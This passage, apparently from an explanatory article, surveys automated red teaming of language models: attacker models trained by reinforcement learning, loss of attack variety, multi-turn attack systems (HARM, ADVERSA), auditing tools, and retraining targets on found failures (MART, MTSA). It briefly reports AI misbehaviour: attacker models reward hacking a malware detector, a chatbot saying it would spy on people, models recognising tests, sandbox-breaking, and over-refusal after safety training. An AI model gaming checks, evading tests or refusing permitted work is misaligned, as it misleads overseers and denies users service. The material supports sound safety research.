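In reinforcement learning, the questioner writes new questions during training, and each update makes it more likely to write those whose reward was higher than expected. It can therefore find questions that plain sampling missed. Perez and colleagues started from the supervised version and used a reward of −log(1 − *r*), which is 0.7 when *r* is 0.5, 2.3 when *r* is 0.9 and 4.6 when *r* is 0.99. Text without a question mark received a reward of −3. A small added network predicted the reward, and the update depended on how much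 the actual reward differed from the prediction.

This procedure can collapse into repeating one question that scores well. To prevent that, the team penalised the questioner for moving away from its starting version. They minimised

α × KL + (1 − α) × *L*,

where *L* is the reinforcement learning loss and KL is the KL divergence from the starting version's probabilities for the next word. If *p* is the trained model's probability for each possible next word and *q* the starting version's, the divergence is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all the words. Say the library's questioner began with a 1% probability of writing "hospital" at some point in a sentence. If training raises this to 2% and scales the other words down evenly, the divergence is about 0.004. If training raises it to 50%, the divergence is about 1.6. Small changes cost almost nothing, while a fixation on one word is expensive.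 A lower α makes the fixation cheaper.

### Success and variety in DeepMind's results

The team compared the methods on equal numbers of questions, and included questions that crowdworkers had written to provoke chatbots.

| Method | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Past successes as examples | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised training | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
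| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Written by people | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences a question shares with others from the same method, so a high value means little variety. It rises slowly down the table, then jumps when the penalty drops from 0.4 to 0.35. With a penalty of 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", in variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

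The questioner had found a real but narrow weakness, and some of it looks mild. In the replies about invisibility that Perez and colleagues print, the chatbot says it would spy on people or get away with things. Every percentage comes from the classifier, so the 42.3% may partly reflect how it scores replies on one topic.

The better method depends on what the developer wants to know. Plain sampling needed about 27 questions for each flagged reply, while reinforcement learning at α = 0.3 needed between two and three. The trained questioner is a better model of a user who has found a trick and keeps using it. For a list of things to fix, I would rather have the 18,444 failures from plain sampling, which were easy to collect and far more varied.

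Perez and colleagues sorted them into 100 clusters and found separate faults, such as going along with a question's unethical premise or answering vulgarly when asked about embarrassing moments.

A higher success rate can also come with more offensive questions. The team repeated the second method with a 7-billion-parameter questioner and favoured successful examples more and more strongly. Offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4% and Self-BLEU barely changed, but the share of offensive questions rose from 6.8% to 36.1%. A developer mainly worried about polite users would learn less from those questions, and could not detect the change from the success rate or the variety measure.

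Plain sampling was enough to find other kinds of fault. Among the replies to the same 500,000 questions, the team found 1,709 that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. In another experiment, the questioner wrote names of groups of people and question templates to fill with them. Because no single reply could show a difference between groups, the team compared the share of offensive replies for each group. They found that the chatbot spoke more offensively about majority groups, such as white men, than about many minorities.

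### The group-relative update

The 2026 training studies described here use some form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The questioner makes several attempts at the same goal, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average instead of using a network to predict rewards.

For Liu and colleagues, a group is the twelve attempts at one of the round's four goals. Each attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

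*A* = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + 0.1).

In a group of twelve attempts where one earns 0.9 and the others earn 0.1 each, the mean is 2.0 / 12, or about 0.167, and the standard deviation is about 0.221. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.733 / (0.221 + 0.1), or about 2.28, and each of the others gets −0.067 / (0.221 + 0.1), or about −0.21. The advantages add up to zero, and they push the questioner towards the successful attempt and slightly away from each of the others.

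The update then multiplies each advantage by the average log-probability of the words in that attempt and adjusts the model's weights to increase the sum of these products. Words in the successful attempt become more likely, including those that had nothing to do with its success. If the successful question to the library's chatbot opened with "Good morning", the update gives each word of the greeting the same weight as each word of the hospital story.

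The 0.1 in the formula keeps trivial differences from producing large advantages. If the best attempt had earned 0.12 and the others 0.10, its advantage would be only 0.17. Without the 0.1, it would be 3.32, the same as for a lone winner at 0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation alone removes the size of the gap. The bank team also clips advantages to between −4 and 4, but this has no effect with twelve attempts, since the formula can't exceed 3.32 even without the 0.1.

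The questioner learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward, because every advantage is zero. This problem is common early in training. Tava's questioner makes sixteen attempts at each request and receives 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the first few updates, about 4% of attempts succeeded and only 39% of groups contained both a success and a failure, compared with 89% of groups by the end. Liu and colleagues reduce the problem with graded scores, which give a partly compliant reply more reward than a refusal. For systems that filter incoming messages, they can also give partial reward to an attack that passes the filter but is then refused. They drop groups whose rewards hardly differ, along with any attempt for which the target or scorer malfunctioned.

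The two teams disagree about how to account for the length of an attempt. Liu and colleagues average over the words in each attempt so that long attempts don't carry more weight. Tava cites earlier research which found that this averaging favours long answers, especially wrong ones, because it spreads the penalty for a failure over more words. Tava therefore divides by a constant instead. The attacks still grew to between 1.16 and 2.07 times their original length over the three runs, so the choice of divisor can't fully explain the growth.

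Some developers want to reward the questioner for more than success. *Learning to Attack and Defend* describes one reward for getting the target to comply and another for following the assigned strategy. The system standardises each reward within the group before adding them, so that the one with the widest spread doesn't dominate the sum.

### How group-relative training loses variety

Tava measured the loss of variety over three training runs. The questioner was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the target, a small Phi-4 model, was also retrained after every second update of the questioner. At each check, the questioner wrote eight attacks for each of the 26 development requests. A separate model converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Tava calculated the average distance between attacks on the same request. Retained variety is this average divided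 by the average for the untrained questioner, so 1 means no change and 0.75 means a quarter of the variety has been lost.

After 24 updates, the three runs kept 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of their starting variety. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%. In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level before falling, so a developer who checked only the first few updates could have concluded that training was making the questions more diverse.

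Longer attacks tend to lie closer together on this measure, so some of the fall comes from attacks getting longer. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The uncertainty intervals are probably too narrow, because Tava decided to stop after seeing that variety had fallen in all three runs. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals also rose from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. No person checked the successes, and Tava acknowledges that bias in the classifier could have contributed to this shift.

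In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) ran three versions of the loop to look for the cause. Success here means the share of all development attacks that worked against the original target.

| | Target retrained | Target fixed | Target retrained, half the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Success after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
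| Variety after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Success after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Variety fell much sooner with a fixed target, but the first two versions ended at similar levels. Retraining the target seems to delay the loss without preventing it. Even the delay is uncertain, because Tava ran each version only once, and the questioners in the first two versions had already diverged before the target's first update, while their settings were still identical.

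Halving the learning rate left the questioner with more variety at the end, partly because it had made less progress. At points where between 40% and 60% of attacks succeeded, the slower questioner was less varied than the one trained at full speed against a changing target.

Tava's best explanation is the reward, which depends only on success. In all 72 updates from the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. An attack that closely resembled a success from the previous update was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. Training on successes therefore makes the questioner's attacks more alike, and the next successes come from this narrower range. By the end, at least 80% of the training attacks in both full-speed versions opened with the same four words. The experiments fit this explanation but don't prove it, because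 none of them changed the reward.

### Rewarding variety

The direct remedy is to reward the questioner for asking something different. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added a reward for novelty, an idea from research on how learning systems explore unfamiliar surroundings. They report wider coverage than existing methods and success at least as high. Beutel and colleagues likewise reward attacks that differ from earlier attempts.

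A simple version adds half of a novelty score to the success score. If the library's questioner submits another hospital story, it might score 0.94 for success and 0.05 for novelty, for a total of 0.965. A question about a delayed flight that scores 0.70 for success and 0.80 for novelty would total 1.10, so training would favour the new idea even though it works less well. Too much weight on novelty would reward irrelevant questions. If novelty counted for twice as much as success, a question about the weather that scored 0 for success and 1 for novelty would total 2.0, while the hospital story would total 1.04.

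Developers can also remove repetition before training. Liu and colleagues discard near-duplicate attacks in every round, but they note that a successful tactic can still crowd out the others. A filter that compares wording will miss the repetition in ten hospital stories that are worded differently. Tava found a similar problem with a measure based on shared three-word sequences, which barely changed while the measure based on meaning fell by about half.

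### Training for goals the questioner has not seen

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted a questioner that could pursue any goal described in ordinary language, even if that goal had no reliable scorer at training time. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. Garak's detectors are mostly programs that search a reply for particular patterns. The team kept these detectors out of the main training and used them to score the questioner on held-out goals.

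For each goal, they had a large Qwen3 model write a rubric of five yes-or-no questions about the target's reply. The model also wrote specific examples of the goal and ways to disguise a request. Combining these gave 36,220 training prompts, so much of the variety came from the prompts rather than from the questioner's own invention. The questioner was Qwen3-8B, a small model with ordinary safety training. It received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output from which the program could not extract an attack. A judge model applied the rubric, and the target itself generally worked better as the judge than a standard Qwen3-8B did.

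On new prompts for the training goals, the version that did best in validation succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.89% for the untrained model. On the held-out goals, the same version succeeded 29.35% of the time, compared with 20.87% for the untrained model. A version trained against Qwen3-8B as the target did better on the held-out goals, averaging 37.8%. However, 29.35% is the fairer estimate of what a developer would get by following the team's procedure, because the 37.8% version was not the one that did best in validation. Both versions improved on the untrained model, but each result comes from a single training run.

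The drop from 85% to 29.35% has at least two causes. The goals were new, and the scorer had changed from a rubric to a detector. On some held-out goals, both the trained and untrained models scored zero because the generated prompts had drifted from what the detector checked for. For example, one goal required the target to produce an image link containing personal data, but the prompts did not make clear that it had to be an image. The detectors also missed some successes, including code in languages they did not cover.

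The questioner's success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the data, but its success on some held-out goals peaked earlier. The team suspects that it was overfitting to the training goals after the first pass, which they would have had no sign of without the held-out goals.

Successful attacks from the untrained model were, on average, slightly more varied than those from the best trained versions. But among the trained versions, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks. This differs from the pattern within Tava's runs. The supplied examples and disguises may explain the difference, because a questioner that follows its prompts closely will produce different attacks for different prompts.

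The team then added a reward for attacks that differed from a fixed set written by the untrained model. In one configuration, this slightly reduced success on the training goals but raised it on the held-out ones, and made successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's. With the settings that had otherwise worked best, the reward made training collapse, and the questioner succeeded very rarely even on the training goals. The two rewards had equal weight in both cases, and the team lacked the computing power to try other weights.

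They kept the detectors out of training because of their early experiments. They had first trained a questioner on one goal at a time, using that goal's detector to supply the reward, and found more reward hacking, where the questioner earned reward without achieving the goal. Some questioners copied the example in their prompt. The one that sought malware learned to ask vaguely for a security script, because the detector checked only whether the reply contained code.

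With many goals and rubric-based rewards, the team found no significant examples of this. They credit the detailed prompts and the variety of rubrics. It's unclear from the comparison which of these helped, because the number of goals, the prompts and the scorer all changed together. The malware detector's weakness also carried over to the final test, where the target sometimes refused the exact request but supplied related code.

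## Running conversations of several turns

If the library's chatbot refuses to cancel a late fee, a real reader might mention the hospital, ask what exceptions exist, or simply ask again. A questioner that writes isolated questions can't do any of this. In a conversation of several turns, it writes each question after reading the earlier questions and replies. If *x* stands for questions and *y* for replies, it draws question *i* from

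*p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁, *y*ᵢ₋₁),

and a single-turn test is the case where *i* is 1.

Replies in the same conversation depend on each other, so a thousand five-turn conversations provide less evidence than five thousand separate tests. The result depends on what each model reads, what the scorer rates, whether the questioner is given the score, and when the conversation ends.

### Design choices

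The target should normally read as much of the conversation as it would in real use. How much the scorer should read is harder to decide. Suppose the library's chatbot says that a hospital stay counts as an exceptional circumstance, then in the next turn that staff always cancel fees in exceptional circumstances, and finally, "So there's nothing more you need to do." A scorer that reads only the last reply has no reason to flag it. If the scorer reads the whole conversation, it could recognise the promise, but a single score wouldn't show which turn went wrong.

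Developers can score each reply in context by having the scorer read it together with everything before it. This takes more compute, because the scorer rereads the early turns each time. For a ten-turn conversation, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 turns, compared with ten if it reads the finished conversation once.

A fixed number of turns makes conversations easy to compare. Stopping at the first flagged reply saves computing time, but it gives the scorer's mistakes more weight. If the scorer wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply in 26% of harmless ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Each of those would count as a success for the questioner.

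### DeepMind's conversations

DeepMind's 2022 experiments included conversations of up to eight turns. The team tried three adversarial methods: instructing the questioner to provoke the chatbot subtly, adding an opening question from their single-turn tests, and showing the questioner two example conversations in which a chatbot had been offensive at least seven times. They also generated ordinary conversations for comparison, with 4,000 per method.

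With all three adversarial methods, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. The more offensive replies the model had given in a row, the more likely its next reply was to be offensive.

Offensive replies would tend to follow one another even if none caused the next, as long as some conversations were worse than others. Suppose half of all conversations concern a touchy subject, on which 60% of replies are offensive, and half a safe one, on which 10% are. If no reply affects any other, the first reply is offensive 35% of the time. The chance rises to 53% after one offensive reply and 59% after two, because a conversation with offensive replies is probably about the touchy subject. The scorer may have added to the effect, since its input included the conversation so far and an earlier insult could have affected its rating of a later reply.

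The team advised stopping an offensive conversation as soon as possible, which makes sense under either explanation. Deleting the offensive reply from the history would help only if the reply itself causes later offensive replies. A developer could test this by continuing the same conversation twice, once with the offensive reply and once with a polite one in its place.

### HARM

*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* describes HARM, a 2024 system that scores every reply and uses the scores to train the questioner. It starts from a taxonomy of risks. The team defined eight broad categories, such as privacy and misinformation, and had GPT-4 help divide them into 71 axes, 274 groups and 2,255 specific descriptors. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote about 128,000 opening questions in six styles. HARM adjusted its sampling along the way to cover the taxonomy evenly.

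The team started the conversations with 2,000 of these questions and ran each conversation for five turns. The questions came from the five categories in which the targets' replies varied most in safety, so we can conclude little from the results about the other three, which include misinformation and professional advice. Every target received the same opening questions. According to the team, giving the questioner these openings makes it less likely to repeat one successful pattern than having it invent questions from nothing.

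The questioner began as Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chatbot from Meta. Chatbots are usually trained to produce the assistant's side of a conversation, but the HARM team trained this one to produce the human side of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected.

The team then used the scores to improve the questioner against the three most resistant targets. At each turn, the questioner wrote several candidate questions and the target answered all of them. A safety reward model scored the answers, and the team kept the question that drew the least safe answer. They added these questions to the human data and trained the questioner again. This method, called rejection sampling, doesn't update the questioner during the conversation. The team considered such updates too slow over several turns.

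Rejection sampling keeps the question that works best at the current turn, so it may undervalue questions that set up a failure later. The library's questioner might ask "What counts as an exception?" and get a safe answer that makes a broken promise much more likely at the next turn. The method would discard that question for one that did slightly more damage immediately.

Average safety scores fell with every turn for four of the six targets, and fell and then recovered for the other two, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. The team also prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to act as the questioner in 100 conversations with Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than the questioner trained only on human attacks but worse than the one also trained on scores. It was more repetitive and often changed the subject after a refusal. All the targets were small models that are now well out of date, so the design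 is more interesting today than the scores.

### The flipping rate

HARM's main measure is the flipping rate, the share of conversations in which the safety score drops by at least a set amount from one turn to the next. If *r*ᵢ is the score at turn *i*, with high scores meaning safe, and τ is the chosen amount, a conversation of *N* turns counts as flipped when

*r*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ₊₁ ≥ τ for at least one *i* from 1 to *N* − 1.

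Suppose the library scores three conversations this way. Its staff have read a sample of replies and found that those scoring below 0 break the fee rule.

| Conversation | Scores over five turns | Largest drop | Flipped at τ = 4? | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 5, −1, 0, −2 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 6, 4, 2, 0, −2 | 2 | No | Yes |
| C | 9, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | Yes | No |

The flipping rate is 67% because conversations A and C count as flips, but the two that break the rule are A and B. The measure misses B because the chatbot gives way gradually, and it counts C because a very safe reply is followed by a fairly safe one. It would also miss a conversation that scored −2 throughout, because the score never drops.

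*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* describes a flip as a change from "safe" to "unsafe", but its formula has no cutoff between the two. Its results for several values of τ only partly solve this problem. With τ at 2, all three library conversations flip, and with τ at 6, only A does, so B never counts as a flip unless C does too.

Longer conversations are also more likely to flip by chance. If random variation in the scorer produces a large enough drop on 2% of steps, it will flip about 8% of five-turn conversations and about 17% of ten-turn ones. Flipping rates are therefore comparable only between conversations of the same length. This random variation is a concern for HARM, whose reward model picked the safer of two replies only 72.5% of the time on a set of human comparisons. I would also report a simpler figure, the share of conversations with at least one reply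 below a score threshold that people have checked.

### Hiding the score

In HARM, the questioner receives no scores during a conversation, but the scores determine what it learns. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), the questioner received no scores during conversations or training. It was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on examples of attacks, and it saw the whole conversation. Three judges rated each reply from 1 for a firm refusal to 5 for full compliance, so high scores mean unsafe replies. The judges saw the goal and the current reply, but not the earlier turns.

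Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 served as both targets and judges. Each target faced five goals, with one conversation per goal. A conversation ended when the median score reached 4, when the questioner refused twice in a row to write an attack, or after ten turns.

A questioner that reads its score after every turn can learn, within one conversation, which wording the judges wrongly reward. Hiding the score prevents this, so the questioner has to respond to what the target wrote, as a real user would. This protection ends if developers later use the scores to choose training examples.

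Hiding the score from the questioner also weakens the search. Suppose the library's chatbot replies that the desk is usually kind about hospital stays. A questioner that saw a score of 0.45 would know it was getting close, but one without the score might treat the reply as another refusal and change the subject. If it then finds nothing, the library has learned less about its chatbot than it would have from a questioner that could follow the score. ADVERSA didn't run the same conversations with the scores visible, so it can't show how large either effect is.

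The questioner succeeded in four of the 15 conversations. With so few conversations, the true rate for similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Three of the successes came on the first turn, so a single-turn test would have found them too. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first and complied after the questioner reframed the request.

The questioners differed as well as the targets, which may explain why this looks like the opposite of what DeepMind and the HARM team found. ADVERSA's questioner was trained on single-turn attacks, so its strongest attack came in the first question. HARM's opening questions came from a general list, and its questioner only began adapting to the target on the second turn.

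In the unsuccessful conversations, scores settled at 1 or 2 by the later turns. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the targets may have detected persistent hostile intent and become more cautious. The questioner may also have got worse. In earlier trials of up to 30 turns, it gradually dropped its goal after about turn 15, copied the target's friendly tone and thanked it for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley then cut the limit to ten turns and told the questioner not to behave this way, but it could still have done so to some extent. Rating the questions as well as the replies would help to distinguish the two explanations.

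The averages for each turn are also hard to compare because they cover different sets of conversations. Three conversations scored 5 on the first turn and then ended, which removed the highest scores from every later average. The average would have fallen even if no target had become more cautious.

The questioner also refused to write an attack three times, always in conversations with Gemini. Owiredu-Ashley warns that these refusals make Gemini look more resistant than it was, and describes the loss as three of ten possible turns. But the reported averages imply about 41 turns with Gemini, so the loss was closer to 7% and probably matters little. Refusals could matter a great deal with an untrained questioner, because GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests.

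### Where ADVERSA's judges disagreed

The three judges agreed on all four successes, each giving a score of 4 or 5. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2. When GPT-5.2 first refused the request that later succeeded, two judges gave the refusal a 1, and Gemini gave it a 2 because it acknowledged the topic.

This kind of disagreement can't change the success rate, because a reply needs a median of 4 to count. But it does affect the turn-by-turn scores, which are the main thing ADVERSA set out to measure. A rise from 1 to 2 may mean that the target is weakening or only that it refused more politely. The library could avoid the problem by merging the two levels, since its staff don't need to distinguish polite refusals from blunt ones.

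Owiredu-Ashley also argues that taking the median prevented mistakes that individual judges would have made. Establishing this would require human labels, which the study lacks. The judges may have made the same errors, especially since none of them had access to the earlier turns. Each judge also rated replies from its own model, but 15 conversations are too few to show whether that made it more lenient.

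### Testing reasoning instead of harm

The questioner can also look for weaknesses in knowledge or reasoning. *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop whose history is a set of answered test questions rather than a chat. The target first takes an ordinary multiple-choice test and writes out its reasoning. A second model, the evaluator, reads some of the right and wrong answers and the reasoning behind them, proposes a weakness, and writes a new question to test it.

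Suppose the library tests whether its chatbot understands the lending rules, and the chatbot's reasoning shows that it applies the first exception in a rule but ignores the second. The evaluator could then ask about a reader to whom both exceptions apply, to check whether the weakness is real.

An evaluator that looks for wrong answers may write faulty questions, because a question with no correct option also produces wrong answers. Brown and colleagues therefore prompted a strong general model to check each question for correctness, difficulty and relevance, without training it for the job. It rejected 40% to 70% of the questions, depending on the subject. A separate program removed another 20% to 50% for being too similar to existing questions.

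Twenty people checked the verifier on only 20 questions. The majority agreed with it on every one, although labellers agreed with each other just 71% of the time. Some faulty questions may still have got through. One published example, about the shape of falling raindrops, has two options marked C and more than one defensible answer.

Telling the evaluator which answers were wrong made its new questions about merger agreements significantly harder, and showing it the target's reasoning made them harder still. This supports the view that hiding results from a questioner weakens its search. But showing it the reasoning made no difference for questions about common misconceptions.

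The forecasting test needed no learned scorer or judge to rate the answers, because the team could check the target's probabilities against each other. If *a* is the probability of one event, *b* the probability of a second event given the first, and *c* the probability of both, then *c* should equal *ab*. The team measured the violation as

|*ab* − *c*| / √(*ab*(*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)) + *c*(1 − *c*) + β),

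where β is a small constant. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that the library will extend its hours, and a 40% chance that visits will rise if it does. The chance of both should be 20%. If the model says 35%, the violation is about 0.26.

Inconsistency was about twice as high on the new questions as on the original ones, and it depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 0.33 on questions from Llama-3.1-70B and 0.62 on questions from DeepSeek-R1, so even with an exact scoring rule, the result depends on both the questioner and the target.

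### What developers use now

Anthropic's published tools use prompted judges. In Petri, the judge scores only the finished conversation, so the auditor has no score to guide its questions. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool that measures how often one behaviour, such as sycophancy, appears across many generated scenarios. Its judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

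| | Scorer | What the scorer reads | When the conversation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | Trained reward model | Each reply | After five turns |
| ADVERSA | Three prompted judges | Each reply, without earlier turns | On success, after two refusals in a row by the questioner, or after ten turns |
| Petri | Prompted judge | The whole conversation | When the auditor ends it |
| Bloom | Prompted judge | The whole conversation | When the questioner has elicited the behaviour or reaches the turn limit |

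Early versions of Petri's auditor rarely rolled a conversation back after a refusal. They kept pressing, which usually produced more refusals, so Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions to encourage earlier rollbacks. Rolling back removes the refusal from the target's history, so the next question is a fresh attempt at the same point. If the auditor finds a failure after 20 rollbacks, it has made 21 attempts, and a report that counts them as one conversation will make the failure look easier to find than it was.

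The judges are usable but inconsistent. When the same judge scored a Petri conversation twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI targets as less misaligned than other judges did. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 conversations by hand for Bloom and compared the rankings with those of 11 judges. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. That correlation is probably slightly too high, because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and one other model.

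Bloom's results also show that one conversation per scenario isn't enough. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios that nearly always or almost never produced the behaviour gave steady scores, but scores for those in between could vary from run to run. ADVERSA ran only one conversation per goal, so its results can't show whether a failure is reliable or occasional.

Anthropic has combined Petri 3.0, the current version, with Bloom and given it an add-on that runs tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software. The aim is to make tests harder for models to recognise. Models recognising tests is a growing problem, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

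In July 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model to date on an "automated behavioral audit". According to a third-party summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, the audit ran 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and used a separate model as judge. That averages about two sessions per scenario, enough to compare models broadly but too few for a reliable estimate on any one scenario.

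Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives multi-turn results by subject. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. It is unclear whether the scorer used for these results was trained or prompted.

OpenAI runs automated attacks at a large scale but has published less about how it scores them. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest internal attackers. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It's unclear how many of these tests run over several turns, or whether the scorer is trained or prompted.

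The public evidence about Google is older. Google DeepMind's 2025 account of automated attacks on Gemini concerns instructions hidden in material the model reads, and it does not establish what kind of scorer Google uses for conversations today.

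## Training the target on what the loop finds

Once the library knows which questions lead its chatbot to cancel late fees, it can retrain the chatbot on them. It needs good replies to those questions, because the chatbot has to learn what to write instead. It also has to keep the chatbot from refusing innocent questions about fees. This fault, called over-refusal, is the main side effect of retraining a model on attacks.

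### MART step by step

MART, which Ge and colleagues built at Meta in 2023, retrains both the questioner and the target with supervised training. Both started as a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that the team had trained on about 3,850 everyday instructions and answers, so that it could follow requests but had little safety training.

The team also put together about 2,400 seed prompts, without replies, and labelled each by subject and by style of attack. About 1,700 were for training, and the rest became a test set called SafeEval. The questioner first learned from pairs of seed prompts with the same labels. Given one prompt of a pair, it had to write the other, which taught it to produce variants. Each round then had five steps:

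1. The questioner receives prompts that succeeded in the previous round (in the first round, seed prompts) and writes similar ones.
2. The target answers each new prompt.
3. Two reward models score every reply, one for safety and one for helpfulness. High scores mean safe and helpful.
4. If the safety score is below a threshold, the new prompt counts as a success. The team trains the questioner to write this prompt when given the earlier one that led to it.
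5. If the reply scores above a threshold on both measures, the team trains the target to give that reply.

For the target's replies, thresholds of 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness worked best. Suppose the library uses these thresholds and counts a question as successful when the safety score is below 0.5.

| Chatbot's reply to the hospital question | Safety | Helpfulness | What the library does |
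|---|---|---|---|
| "I've cancelled the fee for you." | 0.04 | 0.75 | Trains the questioner on the question |
| "I can't talk about fees." | 0.95 | 0.15 | Uses neither |
| "The desk will probably cancel it." | 0.65 | 0.60 | Uses neither |
| "Only staff can cancel a fee. Tell the desk that you were in hospital." | 0.96 | 0.85 | Trains the chatbot on the reply |

The helpfulness threshold keeps blunt refusals out of the training data. In one of Meta's examples, somebody asks what a person who wanted to avoid tax would ask an accountant. The target says that evading tax is illegal and lists questions about legal ways to pay less. That reply went into training because it scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness. A plain refusal of a different request had the same safety score but was excluded because it scored only 0.27 for helpfulness.

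With these rules, the target learns mostly from questions it already answers well. If the chatbot breaks a promise in its reply to the hospital question, the question helps train the questioner, but the chatbot gets no example of a better reply. The library has to hope that what the chatbot learns from good replies to similar questions carries over to this one.

Ge and colleagues supplemented the data in two of the rounds. In the first, few replies passed both thresholds, so they also had the target answer with a safety instruction before the prompt and added the replies that passed. They dropped the instruction in later rounds because it tended to make an already safer target overcautious. In the last round, they sampled several replies to each prompt to get more that passed.

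### What four rounds achieved

The table gives the share of replies that the safety model scored below 0.5. Anthropic Harmless is a public set of 2,312 adversarial prompts that the team did not train on.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
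| Newly generated questions | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

On SafeEval's 752 prompts, the number of flagged replies fell from 236 to 36. The first round reduced the number by 120 and the fourth by only eight. The safety model that flagged these replies had also selected the target's training replies, and human raters found a smaller improvement than the flag counts showed.

The bottom row is harder to interpret because the questions changed along with the target. In the second round, the target did better on both fixed sets, but new questions succeeded slightly more often, so the questioner was improving at least as fast as the target. After that, the questioner's success rate fell by two-thirds. The target may have become much safer, or the questioner may have become less effective. A developer could distinguish these by saving every version of both models and testing each questioner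 against each target. If the second round's questions still worked on the final target more often than the fourth round's did, that would show the questioner had become less effective.

Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the loop no longer produced enough training data. At a success rate of 10%, the questioner gets about 100 successes to learn from per thousand new questions, compared with about 320 in the second round. The target's safety scores had also almost stopped improving. They suggested that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop, written by people or generated by other methods.

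They also tested whether the questioner needed retraining. An automated method that adds an optimised string of characters to a prompt drew the most harmful replies in the first round, but lost much of its effect once the target had trained on its attacks. A questioner with fixed weights that read examples of earlier attacks had the lowest success rate of the methods they compared. Both results favour retraining the questioner as the target changes.

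### Training on whole conversations

MART has four rounds of training, but every conversation in it is a single turn. Trained this way, the library's chatbot could learn to refuse the hospital question and still answer it after three friendly messages.

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the loop to conversations of up to five turns. They ran three rounds on two 7-billion-parameter targets, Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and drew 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts in each round. The questioner, also based on Zephyr, wrote its reasoning about the conversation before each question. They rewarded it for getting unsafe replies from the target and for varying its questions.

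When training on conversations, it is hard to decide which reply to correct. If the library corrects only the final broken promise, its chatbot may still tell readers early on that a hospital stay counts as an exceptional circumstance, the claim that led to the promise.

Guo and colleagues therefore judge a reply by how the conversation ends. They take the conversation up to some turn, sample two alternative replies, and let the questioner and target continue from each until the end. A reward model that combines safety and helpfulness then scores both endings. If *r* and *r*′ are the two replies, *R* and *R*′ the scores of their endings, and *s* the conversation so far, training minimises

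[ (1/η) × ( log(π(*r*|*s*) / π₀(*r*|*s*)) − log(π(*r*′|*s*) / π₀(*r*′|*s*)) ) − (*R* − *R*′) ]².

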